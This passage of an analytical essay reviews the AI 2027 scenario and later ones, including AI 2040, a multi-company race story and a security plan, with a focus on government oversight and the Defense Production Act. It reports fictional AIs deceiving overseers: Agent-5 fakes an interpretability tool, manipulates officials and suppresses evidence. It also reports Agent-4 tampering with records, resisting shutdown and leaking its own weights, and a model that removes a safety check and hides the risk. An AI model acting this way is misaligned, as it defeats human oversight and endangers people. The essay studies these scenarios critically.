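The committee might give up its power if its members disagree. Members who favored democracy could warn Congress or the press, and Congress would probably demand control for itself. Congress would be helpless if all the AI systems in the government and military opposed it. But a divided committee could not use the systems for only one side, so Congress would have real influence. Members might also be unwilling to defend the less democratic position in public. If several hundred legislators shared control, more of the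 people in charge would care about outsiders, and power might eventually return to the public.

Alternatively, ambitious members could remove the others or buy them off with small concessions. Some might fear losing power because superintelligent investigators could then uncover their past crimes. Taking power would also be unusually easy, because their AI systems could find a nonviolent strategy that was very unlikely to fail. Since Safer-4 could foresee all this, the appendix suggests that the real struggle would happen in 2028, and that by 2030 the members would probably know who had won even if outsiders did not.

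Another appendix, on power grabs, describes two ways someone could take over. In the first, the armed forces come to depend on AI-controlled drones and robots, so whoever commands the AI systems no longer needs soldiers to obey. In the second, a leader replaces subordinates with loyal AI systems and uses their superior political advice while denying it to rivals, perhaps keeping elections for show.

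A formal position can be enough to start either process. If the Spec told AI systems to obey the chief executive, he could order them to build successors that were secretly loyal to him. The appendix suggests this would probably not be illegal. A president could claim command of military AI systems as commander in chief. Putting officials on the committee therefore adds a check on the executives, but it also gives the president a position he could use to seize control.

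The same appendix describes possible safeguards. Developers could train military systems to refuse to help with coups, to follow the law, and to stay out of a constitutional crisis when the law is unclear. They could also share advanced capabilities widely and let many people monitor the use of the strongest ones. The committee adopts weaker versions of the last two safeguards. It gives the two major parties equal campaign help and lets its own members read the logs.

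### How the committee loses control in the race ending

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue with some safety fixes. The company modifies the Spec and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. This removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful and designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The alignment team sends more urgent memos, but company leaders ignore them.

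OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. It keeps the older systems as monitors, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete, and Agent-4 is working with Agent-5. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system, whose code people can still read but cannot understand.

Agent-5 has access to the company's messages and email and is better at office politics than any group of humans. It can tell what evidence would make the committee stop the project and prevents that evidence from appearing. It also produces evidence that encourages the committee to trust it, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts that passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

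The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom to run power plants and data centers, develop products, lobby the government and help the military. China's leader is frightened by his own researchers' evidence that AI systems may not be under control, and he offers major concessions for a treaty to pause development. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

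By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of them do so for hours a day. It gives them excellent advice and gradually influences their decisions. In 2028 it still needs permission for important decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Nobody abolishes the committee or openly defies it. The AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone in 2030.

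AI 2027 argues in an appendix on persuasion that Agent-5 wouldn't need unusual persuasive ability to talk people into giving up so much power. The story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The officials already believe that the system is safe, have seen no disaster, and are afraid of China. They are also worried about many other things, such as the opposition party and unemployment. Agent-5 only has to support what they already want to believe. This makes the failure of oversight more plausible, although the ending still assumes that Agent-5 can fool every technical check.

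### Why state involvement does not decide the outcome

In both endings of AI 2027, the government has the same role at OpenBrain when the committee votes. The endings then differ in whether the committee can get evidence that the suspect system does not control. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting one another. In the race ending, the committee's evidence increasingly comes from Agent-5. Adding officials to the committee would not have helped if they relied on the same reports.

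OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down before the President merges the companies, so the merger doesn't explain why the slowdown ending goes well. The extra compute helps OpenBrain regain the lead it lost by shutting Agent-4 down, but the larger committee soon faces the same pressure to hurry. In April 2028 some researchers beg for more time before building systems beyond Safer-4. AI systems wrote most of the tests and the argument that Safer-4 is safe, so people might have no way of finding out if earlier alignment work had failed. OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind, and the committee survives this second gamble because the alignment work happened to succeed.

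Kokotajlo and his coauthors acknowledge that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. They think slowing down was the better choice at the vote, but they don't endorse many of the decisions in either ending. They describe the slowdown ending as muddling through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles." They also claim that many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and they invite those companies to publish their own scenarios.

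In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the recommendations it had promised as *AI 2040*, which describes a path on which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek would continue to train models, but in data centers that both governments could inspect and under a shared limit on how capable the models could be. He expects the likely alternative to be the one in AI 2027, "oligarchy or extinction." According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 instead combines the leading American developers under one committee.

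Governments would still have a great deal of power over AI under the plan. In an online discussion titled *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan accepted that the United States and China might start with it and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but argued that the other proposed plans have the same weakness.

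## How AI 2027's government was modeled, and how plausible critics found it

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the President lets a private company build superintelligence and shares control of it with the company's leaders. Kokotajlo and his coauthors had no close historical case to copy. They wrote and rewrote the story period by period and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play governments, companies or AI systems. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

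AI 2027's technical forecast has firmer support than its political one. For 2025 and 2026, the technical forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. AI 2027 says its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and nearly all of the US government's actions in the scenario come after that. The main exception is the first defense contract, whose form was also uncertain. No trend line exists for how presidents treat AI companies, so the guesses about the White House could be wrong even if AI improved exactly on schedule. AI 2027 compares its task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and considers it worth attempting for the same reason that the US military runs war games about Taiwan.

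### The tabletop exercises

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* a game that the AI 2027 team ran after publishing the scenario. About a dozen people took part. One played the US President, another his chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace of the scenario. Dice determined the AI's values, and his would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

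AI 2027's introduction gives the number of exercises but not what the players acting as President chose, so readers can't tell whether most of them left the company private, as the President in the story does.

In one later exercise, the designers made the American executive branch more competent and more worried about AI than they expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In another, they gave those qualities to China instead, and the AIs won easily. Two games prove little, but in both the designers set the President's attitude to AI in advance, so they were exploring its consequences rather than its likelihood.

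Other groups have run similar games. In Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, players represent states such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build transformative AI. Its facilitators saw races destabilize the simulated world, corporate and national interests collide, and unexpected crises change the course of AI development. Players often reached international agreements, but these proved fragile.

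The research organization RAND runs a larger series of games called Infinite Potential, whose goal RAND's Rich Girven described as "not prediction but preparedness." He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people in each two-hour game.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the RAND scenario closest to AI 2027. Participants hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks Washington for direct support. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or slow down Chinese work, while those who emphasized safety would accept a smaller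 lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act faster than normal government processes allow.

The participants' reactions provide some evidence for AI 2027, but the company's request does not, because RAND wrote it into the scenario. AI 2027's committee splits 6–4 over a similar choice between speed and safety, and its White House also avoids normal processes by amending a contract instead of asking Congress to pass a law.

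Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, gives less support to AI 2027's story. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants first faced a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and learned a week later in game time that AI agents outside anyone's control had launched it. Participants said that a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. AI 2027's defense officials mainly fear that a rogue AI would side with a foreign enemy, as the rival city-states of Mexico sided with Cortés against Tenochtitlan. The threat of a rogue AI could therefore push a real administration toward China or away from it.

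RAND has also run games about an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*) and games for European officials (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The table compares the exercises.

| Exercise | Games and players | Who plays the government |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's exercises | About 25 games before publication; about a dozen players in Adler's later game | A President and, in Adler's game, a chief of staff |
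| Intelligence Rising | 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play | Players acting for whole states |
| Two Moonshots | 6 games | Advisers to the President |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 games, 50 players | Members of the National Security Council |
| Viral Uplift | 10 games, 119 players | Senior officials, analysts and other experts |
| European exercises | 3 games, 15 to 20 players each | Cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France |

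### What role-play can and cannot show

Games like these are good at showing what officials would argue about and what information they would lack. In Robot Insurgency, for example, players realized that they could not choose a response without knowing who had attacked, and that they had no plan for shutting down only the systems at risk. Any administration would probably face these problems, whatever its politics.

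The games are much weaker evidence about what a particular president would decide. In Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, participants advise a President whom nobody plays. Smith and colleagues asked players to represent the interests of their assigned office without imitating anyone who had held it. Only 17 of their 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same game. Players also don't face the consequences that a president does from voters, donors, lawsuits and his own party.

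Even a lopsided set of results would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose no player acting as President nationalized the company in 25 independent games. If each player had a 10% chance of doing so, that result would still occur 7% of the time (0.9^25). So 25 games could hardly rule out a one-in-ten chance of nationalization, and that chance would apply to the kind of people who come to AI exercises, not to a president.

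Players can also miss moves that a real actor would make. One critic of the slowdown ending asked why Agent-4 would let OpenBrain lock its shared memory. The critic suggested that it could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or exposed the misdeeds of committee members who favored caution. AI 2027's team found these strategies plausible, though perhaps risky for the AI, and said none of them had come up in its games. Politicians also surprise experts, so the exercises may have missed some of the government's options.

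### Whether officials would act so late

AI 2027's officials mostly act after something has already gone wrong. Smith and colleagues at RAND similarly think the government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, and more likely to develop policy through crises. This agreement makes the scenario's account slightly more credible, though neither group has seen a government face AGI.

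In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest why people might not stay alarmed by AI advances. They observe that over the past decade, ideas that sounded like science fiction kept coming true, while the range of respectable opinion shifted just fast enough to stay slightly ahead of existing technology. If that continues, officials will see each new ability as only slightly beyond what they expected, and few will feel that a line has been crossed.

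Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the scenario underestimated how unhappy the public would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* defended the claim that the public response would be limited. The disagreement matters because public anger finally brings Congress into the story in October 2027. The scenario predicts that people will dislike OpenBrain, whose net favorability is falling toward −40% by the summer, but won't care enough about AI to make politicians act. That is plausible for a danger most voters never see, but a single hacking attack that shut down hospitals or banks could change it within days.

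Philip also thought the writers underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States. Many readers agreed, and the team promised a longer defense of its view. If the critics are right, the government would probably intervene more than it does in the race ending, because the White House plans to seize rivals' data centers only if America's lead is in danger.

The online essay *AI 2027 thoughts* questions whether anyone can predict the government's reaction. Its author thinks much may depend on whether Trump or Vance is president in 2027. The author also finds 2030 more plausible than 2027 for the key decisions, which would make prediction harder because the president then will be whoever wins the 2028 election. AI 2027's President distrusts flatterers and listens to the technology industry, and a president with a different personality could respond differently to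 the same events.

A president might also act more readily than the one in AI 2027. In early 2026, for instance, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, even though there had been no theft of model weights or runaway AI research. The Cairo Review wrote that the dispute made public a question previously discussed mostly among AI safety specialists, in classified settings and in speculative scenarios. Threatening a company over a contract is still much less drastic than taking it over. In one survey about the government's role in advanced AI, participants gave a 4% chance that the government would nationalize a company midway through building a particular advanced system, and a 14% chance that it would lead a consortium of laboratories to build it. The consortium is closer to the merged project in the slowdown ending.

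### Courts, allies and rival companies

Kokotajlo and Lifland say the courts play a small role because judges would be too slow and too deferential to the President. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that courts have deferred to presidents in past emergencies, from the Civil War to the years after the September 11 attacks. It also warns that AI in secret national security programs could be especially hard to oversee, because the programs are hidden and nobody can fully explain how the AI works.

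In the best-known counterexample, President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed, six to three, on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. So judges will sometimes stop a president in wartime, and quickly by legal standards. But research in the slowdown ending runs at 20 times normal speed, so 55 days would bring three years of normal algorithmic progress. AI 2027's claim that the courts would be too slow is therefore stronger than its claim that they would be too deferential.

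America's allies are passive in the story mainly because they know so little. European governments are as far behind as the British because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models in the European Union. The 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France suggest that senior officials there already take AI crises seriously, but they can do so without knowing what an American company is running internally. In the story, the allies protest as soon as they find out.

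*AI 2027 thoughts* argues that AI companies seem to behave as if first place were worth trillions of dollars, but also as if employees of the second- and third-place companies would each still get something like a billion. If trailing companies really expect that, they have less reason to beg the government to slow OpenBrain down or to give up their independence for seats on a committee. The slowdown ending needs them to be desperate enough to accept that deal.

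AI 2027 also has one clear leader, OpenBrain. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario whose author worked with the AI Futures team, opens in early 2027 with a four-way race. If several companies were level, the President would have no obvious choice of which one should get everyone's compute, and the others could reasonably ask why he had picked a competitor. A clear leader makes the merger much simpler, so anyone who doubts OpenBrain's lead also has reason to doubt the merger.

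### What the Defense Production Act allows

The legal question matters most in the slowdown ending, where the President uses the DPA to close five companies' AGI projects and move most of their compute to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the legal risks of this step. Several of the Act's powers might apply.

Under the priority power, a company that holds a priority defense order can pass that priority on to its own suppliers. If the Pentagon gave OpenBrain a high-priority contract, OpenBrain could demand computing time from cloud companies, but only as much as it needed for the government's work. The power also excludes employment contracts, and suppliers can turn down a buyer who won't meet their usual terms of sale.

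The allocation power covers materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity, limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use, or take or refrain from a particular action. A cap on compute for training advanced models could end an AI project without changing who owns the company. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that he cannot meet defense needs any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country, a much smaller step than shutting down competitors' research.

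The Act also lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among competing companies. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defense against antitrust lawsuits, provided the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The Act also protects companies from damages claims for complying with its orders. A chief executive who worried about shareholders might therefore rather be ordered to act than volunteer.

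These powers fit some parts of the merger better than others.

| Step in the slowdown ending | Closest power | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain uses rivals' computing time | Priority orders | The work must serve the government's order, and suppliers can insist on normal prices |
| Five AGI projects close | Allocation limits on training compute | The President needs a finding of scarcity, and no one has used the power this way |
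| Rivals' chips and data centers change owners | None that clearly applies | Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953 |
| Rivals' executives and staff join OpenBrain | Voluntary agreement | Everyone has to consent |

The transfer of property looks like the weakest step legally. In the steel case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A company could argue that Congress once let presidents take property under this Act but allowed that power to expire, so an order forcing a sale to OpenBrain would amount to a seizure. The government could answer that it was only allocating a scarce resource, and the Act's phrase "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" gives a president broad discretion. An order for computing time would be easier to defend than a forced sale and would give OpenBrain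 most of the same benefit.

Hastings-Woodhouse also reads the Act's wording as permissive but considers its use against AI companies contested in practice. If the rival executives consented, the President could combine a voluntary agreement with orders that nobody challenges. Otherwise, his strongest legal options would be slower and would achieve less than the merger in the story.

### A project with legal safeguards

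Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance to work out how a government project could be less dangerous, if one happened. She proposes a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress over training runs and AI systems' permissions. AI 2027's Oversight Committee instead gets its authority from a contract amendment and consists of company executives and officials.

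Some of her other proposals address failures that occur in the story. She wants technical staff to be able to dissent formally and get a decision, with a representative speaking for them so they can stay anonymous. In AI 2027, the alignment team's warning about Agent-4 gets out only because someone leaks it. She also suggests an emergency alert system modeled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would let both staff and leaders order an emergency pause, and create a special division to prepare for events such as a theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

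She would require reports at regular intervals, whenever an AI system showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time effective compute grew by a set amount. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

An intelligence explosion would make this schedule very hard to keep. At the rate Aschenbrenner reported for 2019 to 2023, effective compute doubled about every three months. If better algorithms supplied half of that growth, they alone would double effective compute about every six months. With research running 50 times faster, as at OpenBrain in October 2027, they would double it every three or four days. The board would have to judge the results of one round of tests before the next began, probably with help from the AI systems it was supposed to be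 checking. Congress would also need to have created the board by then, but in the scenario most legislators first learn about Agent-4 that month.

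## Later scenarios with a state-run or state-directed project (2025–2026)

Most later writing about a government AI project, like Hastings-Woodhouse's, describes a role for the state without predicting that the state will take it. Three works describe that role in detail. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026, is a conditional forecast of what would happen if two assumptions in *AI 2027* were different. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI, is a plan for securing a national project, and *AI 2040* is a recommendation.

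| Work | Trigger | Timing | Form | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | A theft, hospital deaths, a leaked memo and a Chinese lead | Early 2027 to November 2027 | Officials inside three companies, then a forced transfer of compute | The President, with a new Oversight Committee |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Alarming demonstrations, attacks or accidents | No predicted date, but building might have to start in 2025 | A public-private partnership | Probably the Energy Department, with companies doing the work |
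| *AI 2040* | Several alarming advances in AI | A decision in 2028 or 2029 | Regulation of private companies under a deal with China | Each government, over its own companies |

### A race between several American companies

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. In the 2026 scenario, two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it at the start of 2027. Its author narrowed the lead because several real companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. He also assumed that Agent-4, OpenBrain's disloyal AI, would resist a shutdown. He kept the 2027 dates so that readers could compare the two scenarios, and thinks events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035 if AI progress accelerated as fast.

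The close race pushes companies to sell their best systems early to bring in revenue and investment. AI agents replace many software engineers and other remote workers, and unemployment jumps. A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's model to update its medication-dispensing software. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the risk of an overdose but didn't tell the engineers.

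After China stole OpenBrain's Agent-2, the White House had already put military and intelligence staff on all three companies' security teams. It now adds officials in oversight positions. Congress passes a law requiring companies to give the Energy Department their most advanced model weights for national security tests, and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the public learns little about the most dangerous systems until October, and Congress only issues subpoenas.

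In October, a whistleblower leaks evidence against Agent-4. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris system, to test each other while the Energy Department supervises. In a week, they run hundreds of tests that people would have needed months to design. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records and tries to cast suspicion on Elara-3, so the results are ambiguous. The White House still concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, at the risk of losing the race to China. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's executives sit on the Oversight Committee that makes this decision, but here the committee doesn't exist yet, so they have no vote.

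By early November the United States has fallen behind. Agent-4 has secretly let Chinese hackers steal its weights and is helping improve DeepCent's AI. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. Elaris has already absorbed NeuroMorph in a voluntary merger that gave NeuroMorph's shareholders 40% of the combined company. The President then creates an Oversight Committee, like the one in *AI 2027*, to decide anything important to national security. The author calls this nationalization, but Elaris keeps its leaders and a share in decisions, so the arrangement is closer to soft nationalization with a forced transfer of compute.

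The legal basis looks even weaker than in *AI 2027*, where the rival chief executives agree to the merger. This scenario doesn't mention OpenBrain agreeing to the sale or challenging it in court. OpenBrain might have little bargaining power after losing its best system and its reputation, but its shareholders would still have a strong reason to sue.

Having several companies helps only if the government can tell which one to back. Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance of building a trustworthy AI, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But a President who picked at random would get a trustworthy AI only 30% of the time, the same as with one company. The whole gain comes from tests that identify the trustworthy AI, and in this story Agent-4 nearly defeats them. Companies that use similar methods would also tend to fail together.

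Agent-4 then publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that runs it, and offers 15% of American AI compute to countries that accept inspections. Close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Israel, get seats on the Oversight Committee and can vote on a limited set of high-stakes decisions. More than a dozen countries choose Agent-4 anyway. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data center, the AI systems negotiate a settlement among themselves, and the White House accepts it. The public sees the deal as an arms control treaty, and only the highest levels of the US government know that it also gives the two disloyal AIs three-quarters of the resources of space.

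The President has more control over the companies than in *AI 2027*, but he depends on Elara-3 for advice and approves terms that AI systems wrote. The story turns out fairly well for people on Earth because Elara-3 is loyal. The author admits this partly reflects his own view of alignment, which is more optimistic than the rest of the team's.

He argues that the government responds more strongly because people react to AI systems they have used and been harmed by. He also simply assumes that officials are somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed.

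One reader objected that the government and the public would barely react, citing polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue and a survey in which only 28% of people knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. The reader guessed that it would take about 10,000 accidental deaths to change politics, and that the resulting policy would probably be bad. The polls are weaker evidence than they look, because people in the story have already lost jobs to AI when the patients die. But four deaths are a small trigger for a new law, and the story is more convincing if unemployment is the main cause.

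### A plan for a secure national project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year investigating how a government-backed superintelligence project might work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and data center builders, and toured a data center with former special forces operators. They write that if the government starts such a project, officials will recognize the need abruptly and wish they had prepared, but they don't predict that it will start one.

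They mainly argue that the United States has no real lead to protect. They consider it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American AI company. American agencies cannot legally spy on those companies in the same way, so Beijing may sometimes know more about their latest work than Washington does. Security specialists told them the race might end with China stealing what it needs from an American company close to superintelligence, sabotaging the company and finishing the work itself. Speeding up American research before securing it would therefore help China at least as much as the United States.

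Some of the weaknesses are cheap to exploit. One former operator said an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center. The center's security lead estimated repairs would take at least six months, and perhaps a year. The Harrises valued the facility at $2 billion and estimated that protecting it against this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

Other problems would take years to fix. Chinese companies make many of the transformers and other parts that data centers need, and could design them to allow spying or sabotage. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers and keep running even when the server is off. Several teams have studied whether existing data centers could be made secure enough and tentatively concluded that they could not. A project would need new buildings,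 so the Harrises warned in April 2025 that construction might have to start within months.

Any forecast in which a shock moves the government to act has a timing problem. The Harrises doubt that Congress would fund a full project until AI had shown abilities comparable to weapons of mass destruction, and by then it would probably be too late to build securely. If The Project began in 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner expected, it would probably have to use data centers that spies and saboteurs could already reach.

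With help from officials in dozens of agencies, the Harrises chose the Energy Department to oversee the work. The department has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a fast-moving project day to day. The government would supervise the project and monitor its security, the AI systems' behavior and the chain of command, while private companies did the research.

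The companies' investors would also keep paying for much of the project. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal discretionary budget. The Harrises suggest letting investors profit from models that are safe to sell, while the government pays for security, control and oversight, which the market neglects. Aschenbrenner had instead expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars.

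Even a secure project could fail if its leaders missed signs that an AI system was deceiving them or rushed into a superficial fix. If they did control a superintelligence, a few people would hold enormous power, possibly including a political appointee on a four-year term. The Harrises want overseers to talk directly to researchers, because they heard repeatedly that companies filter what officials learn. They would also bar staff from working alone with a highly persuasive AI. They would draw on the rules for nuclear weapons to separate urgent decisions from those that need several people's approval, but they leave open how many people should sign off.

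Much of the evidence is hard to check because most of the sources are anonymous and long passages of the public version are blacked out. Sources who plan attacks professionally may also be inclined to overestimate weaknesses. The damage estimate for the cheap attack is more convincing than the claim about Chinese penetration because it came from the data center's own security lead, but it covers only one facility.

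The Harrises agree with Katzke and Futerman that China would notice a national project, since its electricity use would be impossible to hide, and would try to disrupt it. But they argue that private companies close to superintelligence would provoke the same response. That is a fair point about the research, but the Harrises also want the project to carry out offensive operations against Chinese AI work from the first day, which would give China a further reason to retaliate.

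### Paths where the government stays out or acts too late

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares a national project with three alternatives. The national project would race to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide. In the second scenario, Light-Touch, the government mostly lets companies do as they like. In the third, countries use the threat of sabotage to stop one another from getting too far ahead. In the fourth, they cooperate on an "off switch," the ability to monitor and restrict AI, and could then halt the most advanced work.

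MIRI considers the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on every path except the off switch, so it rejects both a national project and leaving the companies alone. The Harrises' plan combines a national project with sabotage, and MIRI considers each too dangerous on its own. MIRI still wants the government to play a large role, and urges American national security officials to prepare for an international agreement and build the capacity to halt dangerous AI work.

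MIRI says the Light-Touch path most resembles the world of 2025. This path needs no decision by anyone. The reader who doubted the hospital story similarly expected whoever was in power to ignore AI until it was too late. The same reader imagined company heads eventually capturing the government to force it to act, in which case official control would hide private control.

The state might also stay out because AI progress slows, leaving it little reason to take over research. In *The Plateau*, one of five futures in a study by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a shortage of training data limits progress and models in 2026 still fail at basic reasoning. But Kokotajlo points out that people have repeatedly predicted that AI progress would soon stall, and that researchers got past each obstacle within a couple of years.

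### AI 2040 and a deal with China

*AI 2040* is a recommendation, but it also includes a forecast. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively. In the recommended path, called Plan A, America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they plausibly would.

In *Introducing Plan A*, the trigger is a series of "Mythos moments," a reference to Anthropic's Mythos models, that convince Washington it is losing control. Officials also believe that slowing down alone would let China pull ahead, so the President proposes joint rules. China agrees because it shares some of these fears and is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive. In the introduction to their 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end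 of 2028. The interview places the President's decision in 2028 or 2029, at about the same time as that automation or just after it.

The two governments first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of the chips. The plan accounts for the possibility that China might use the remaining 1.5% in secret, and the team calculates that China would then need more than a decade to gain a dangerous lead. That risk is one reason the plan doesn't stop AI research for fifty years.

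Each government regulates its own companies and the other checks the results, with no global agency in command. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials were in constant contact even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI systems share human goals, the governments give those systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear launches and coups, while presidents still make everyday policy.

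Plan A's writers don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report the writers' odds as 5–20% for Plan A or something like it, while Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual estimates of 3–15%. The difference may reflect the broader wording or a later change of mind, since Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate when he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast. Friedman also cites the team's estimate of a 48% chance that an agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 15%, the chance that an agreement is adopted and avoids both outcomes for a decade is 0.15 × 0.52, or about 8%.

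Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi answers similar complaints by arguing that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely. That justifies including one surprising event, but it is a weak defense when the rest of the scenario depends on that event, as Plan A depends on a president choosing it.

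A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement also objected that the scenario never has the US government simply take over the American AI companies. In the story, presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, and the reader thought a takeover would be more popular than any of them with voters who dislike Silicon Valley. The reader noted that the country had once banned alcohol, and doubted that a government that thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China would leave it in private hands.

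The reader overstates the President's legal power to nationalize the companies, since the Defense Production Act no longer allows him to requisition property. The political argument is stronger. Plan A keeps many companies because Kokotajlo opposes a monopoly, whether a president or a few chief executives hold it. But that is a reason not to recommend a takeover, and a candidate seeking votes might not share it.

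Kokotajlo has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow down too. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. Congress could pass such a rule without an agreement with Beijing and without taking over a company.

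### What later writers kept and dropped

The later writers kept Aschenbrenner's expectation that the government would act after a shock. They also left the technical work to private companies, even where officials took command. The Oversight Committee and the forced sale of compute reappear in the Elaris story, but this is weak evidence that either will happen, because Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose its events. Its author also borrowed from *AI 2027* the idea of an AI that enforces a treaty. He was surprised by how closely his ending resembled the slowdown ending, and didn't know whether this reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination.

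Unlike the earlier scenarios, the Elaris story and *AI 2040* have no single dominant company, so there is no obvious company to build a project around. The Pentagon is also no longer central. In the Elaris story and the Harrises' plan, the Energy Department handles testing or oversight. Congress matters more too, since it passes a law in the Elaris story and would have to approve the Harrises' security budget.

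The scenarios disagree most sharply about China. Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty was fanciful, and the Harrises found no national security professional who took cooperation seriously, but *AI 2040* makes a treaty the main purpose of government action. Both sides start from the fact that giant data centers are hard to hide. The Harrises conclude that China will see an American project and attack it, while the AI Futures Project concludes that each country can check whether the other is keeping its promises.

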